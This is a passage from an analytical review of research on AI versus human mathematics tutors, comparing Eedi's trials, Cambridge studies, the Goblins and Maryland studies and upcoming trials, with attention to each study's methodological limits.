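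The flat average may also combine opposite effects for girls and boys. Girls who received tutoring tended to do slightly better on Star Maths, while boys may have done worse, whether the tutor was an AI or a person. If dropouts were spread evenly, each group had only about 90 to 140 students of each sex. The public registration doesn't list a comparison by sex either, so a new trial is needed to confirm this finding.

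### One Cambridge study or two?

Eedi's trials found AI and human tutors about equal, but reports from Cambridge in December 2026 favour human teachers. Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* summarises a study in which teaching mathematics with AI was fast and largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one human tuition. *AI tutors ‘less effective’ than humans for teaching maths* (2026), published the same day in Tes, a British magazine for teachers, is almost certainly about the same study. It reports that one AI tool struggled to give high-quality feedback, and that the researchers consider the evidence for AI tutors "lacking" even though the government plans to offer them to disadvantaged students.

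In a University of Cambridge study of students aged 16 and over at one English college, AI tutoring may have helped students keep trying at hard mathematics problems, but human teachers did better at helping them master the problems and at easing stress. 张 (2026) reported on the study for the Chinese news agency Xinhua in *研究：AI辅导学生掌握难题方面表现不及教师*.

The Press & Assessment study is probably separate from a very similar experiment in the University of Cambridge's *How can we … examine the impact of interactions with LLM chatbot tutors* (2025), in which 150 students at a sixth-form college each worked on eight difficult mathematics questions with an AI tutor, with a human tutor or alone. That researcher wanted to compare students' effort and perseverance, whereas the Press & Assessment summary is about speed, accuracy and effectiveness. But Press & Assessment is part of the university, and the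 announcements came within a day or so of each other, so they could describe different parts of the same research. Until that is settled, the two reports should not count as independent evidence that human teachers do better.

The sixth-form experiment also tested something different from Eedi's trials. Its students worked on a few hard problems in a single sequence, where a good teacher can notice discouragement and change approach. Eedi's students had short text chats, each about one multiple-choice question, so human tutors had less chance to do this.

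AI tutors have matched human ones in longer lessons with adults. *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutors, human tutors on live video calls and no tutoring for people studying for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools. The AI planned the lessons and wrote the practice problems with little guidance, and students made equivalent gains with AI and human tutors. A class of 13-year-olds may have less reason to pay attention than people preparing for an admissions test.

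### Opposite results from the same researcher

A tool's effect may also depend on what students use it for. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes two studies that Jing Liu of the University of Maryland released together in October 2026. In one, about 6,000 middle-school students in Arizona had access to Goblins, a website where teachers assign mathematics problems and an AI tutor helps through text, speech and drawings. Students who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a year-end test than similar students who used Goblins less or not at all.

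Unlike Eedi's trials, this study did not assign students at random. Students who practised more may already have been keener on mathematics, in which case they would have scored higher even without Goblins. Half of the students reached two problems a week, which is high for educational software, but only 6% used Goblins for at least half an hour a week.

Accelerate, which commissioned the study, equates the 0.11 gain with about three additional months of learning. Eedi uses a different conversion and equates its two-year gain of 0.30, nearly three times as large, with about four months. Gains expressed in months are therefore a poor way to compare tools.

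In Liu's other study, a randomised trial in autumn 2025, 15 of 30 Maryland professors added an AI assistant to their courses and the other 15 taught the same courses without it. The assistant reduced students' engagement and lowered their grades. This is stronger evidence of cause and effect than the Goblins result, but weaker evidence about mathematics tutors, because the courses ranged from English to biology and the students were undergraduates using a general assistant. With only 30 professors, differences between the professors could also account for part of the gap.

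The two results are compatible. Goblins offered help with problems a teacher had chosen, and students may have used the Maryland assistant to avoid work. Neither study directly tested whether this explains the difference.

Stanford SCALE's November 2026 review, *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, counts 52 studies that can support causal claims, up from 20 in March. It warns against generalising their findings across American schools.

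### Finding mistakes and helping students learn

In both of Eedi's trials, the platform marked the multiple-choice answer and gave the model the misconception linked to the chosen option. The model only had to respond, so it could not misread a student's handwriting or accept a wrong solution as correct. The trials therefore don't show how much such errors would harm learning in a classroom.

These studies suggest that accuracy is not enough for good tutoring. Teachers changed about a quarter of LearnLM's drafts, mostly for pace, clarity and tone, although the drafts contained few known factual errors. In the Press & Assessment study, the AI was largely accurate but taught less effectively than people did.

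It is harder to tell whether a correct diagnosis helps. In the 2026 trial, adding a student's history did not improve results much, and Groot thinks this was because the AI tutor already had a diagnosis of the misconception behind each wrong answer. That is plausible, but both versions of the tutor had the diagnosis, so the trial could not show whether it helped. A third version without it would have tested this directly, without misleading any child. Lee and colleagues found that a diagnosis made little difference, but they tested only simulated students.

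The diagnosis from Eedi's platform could also be wrong, because some students guess or make careless mistakes, and the published results do not separate these students from the rest. If the AI spent the conversation on a misconception the student did not have, the student might still have answered the next question correctly, and the trial would have counted this as a success.

Goblins probably had to identify some mistakes itself, because students could write and draw their own working. But the study compared students by how much they used Goblins, not by how accurately it identified their mistakes. None of these studies varied how accurately a tutor found mistakes while keeping the rest of the teaching the same.

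Trials now under way will have less human supervision. In September 2026 Eedi began one with more than 15,000 students in which the AI writes to them directly and people step in only when a conversation goes wrong. J-PAL's *Bridging the Gap* describes another trial of Eedi's platform, planned for about 5,900 students in 236 classes over the 2026–27 school year, with Star Maths as the main outcome. In that trial, AI conversations replace the platform's videos and practice questions. Its full year of results may show whether ten weeks was too short. The platform will still infer each student's misconception from answers to its own diagnostic questions, so even a clear gain would be little evidence of how well an AI tutor can find a mistake in a page of working.
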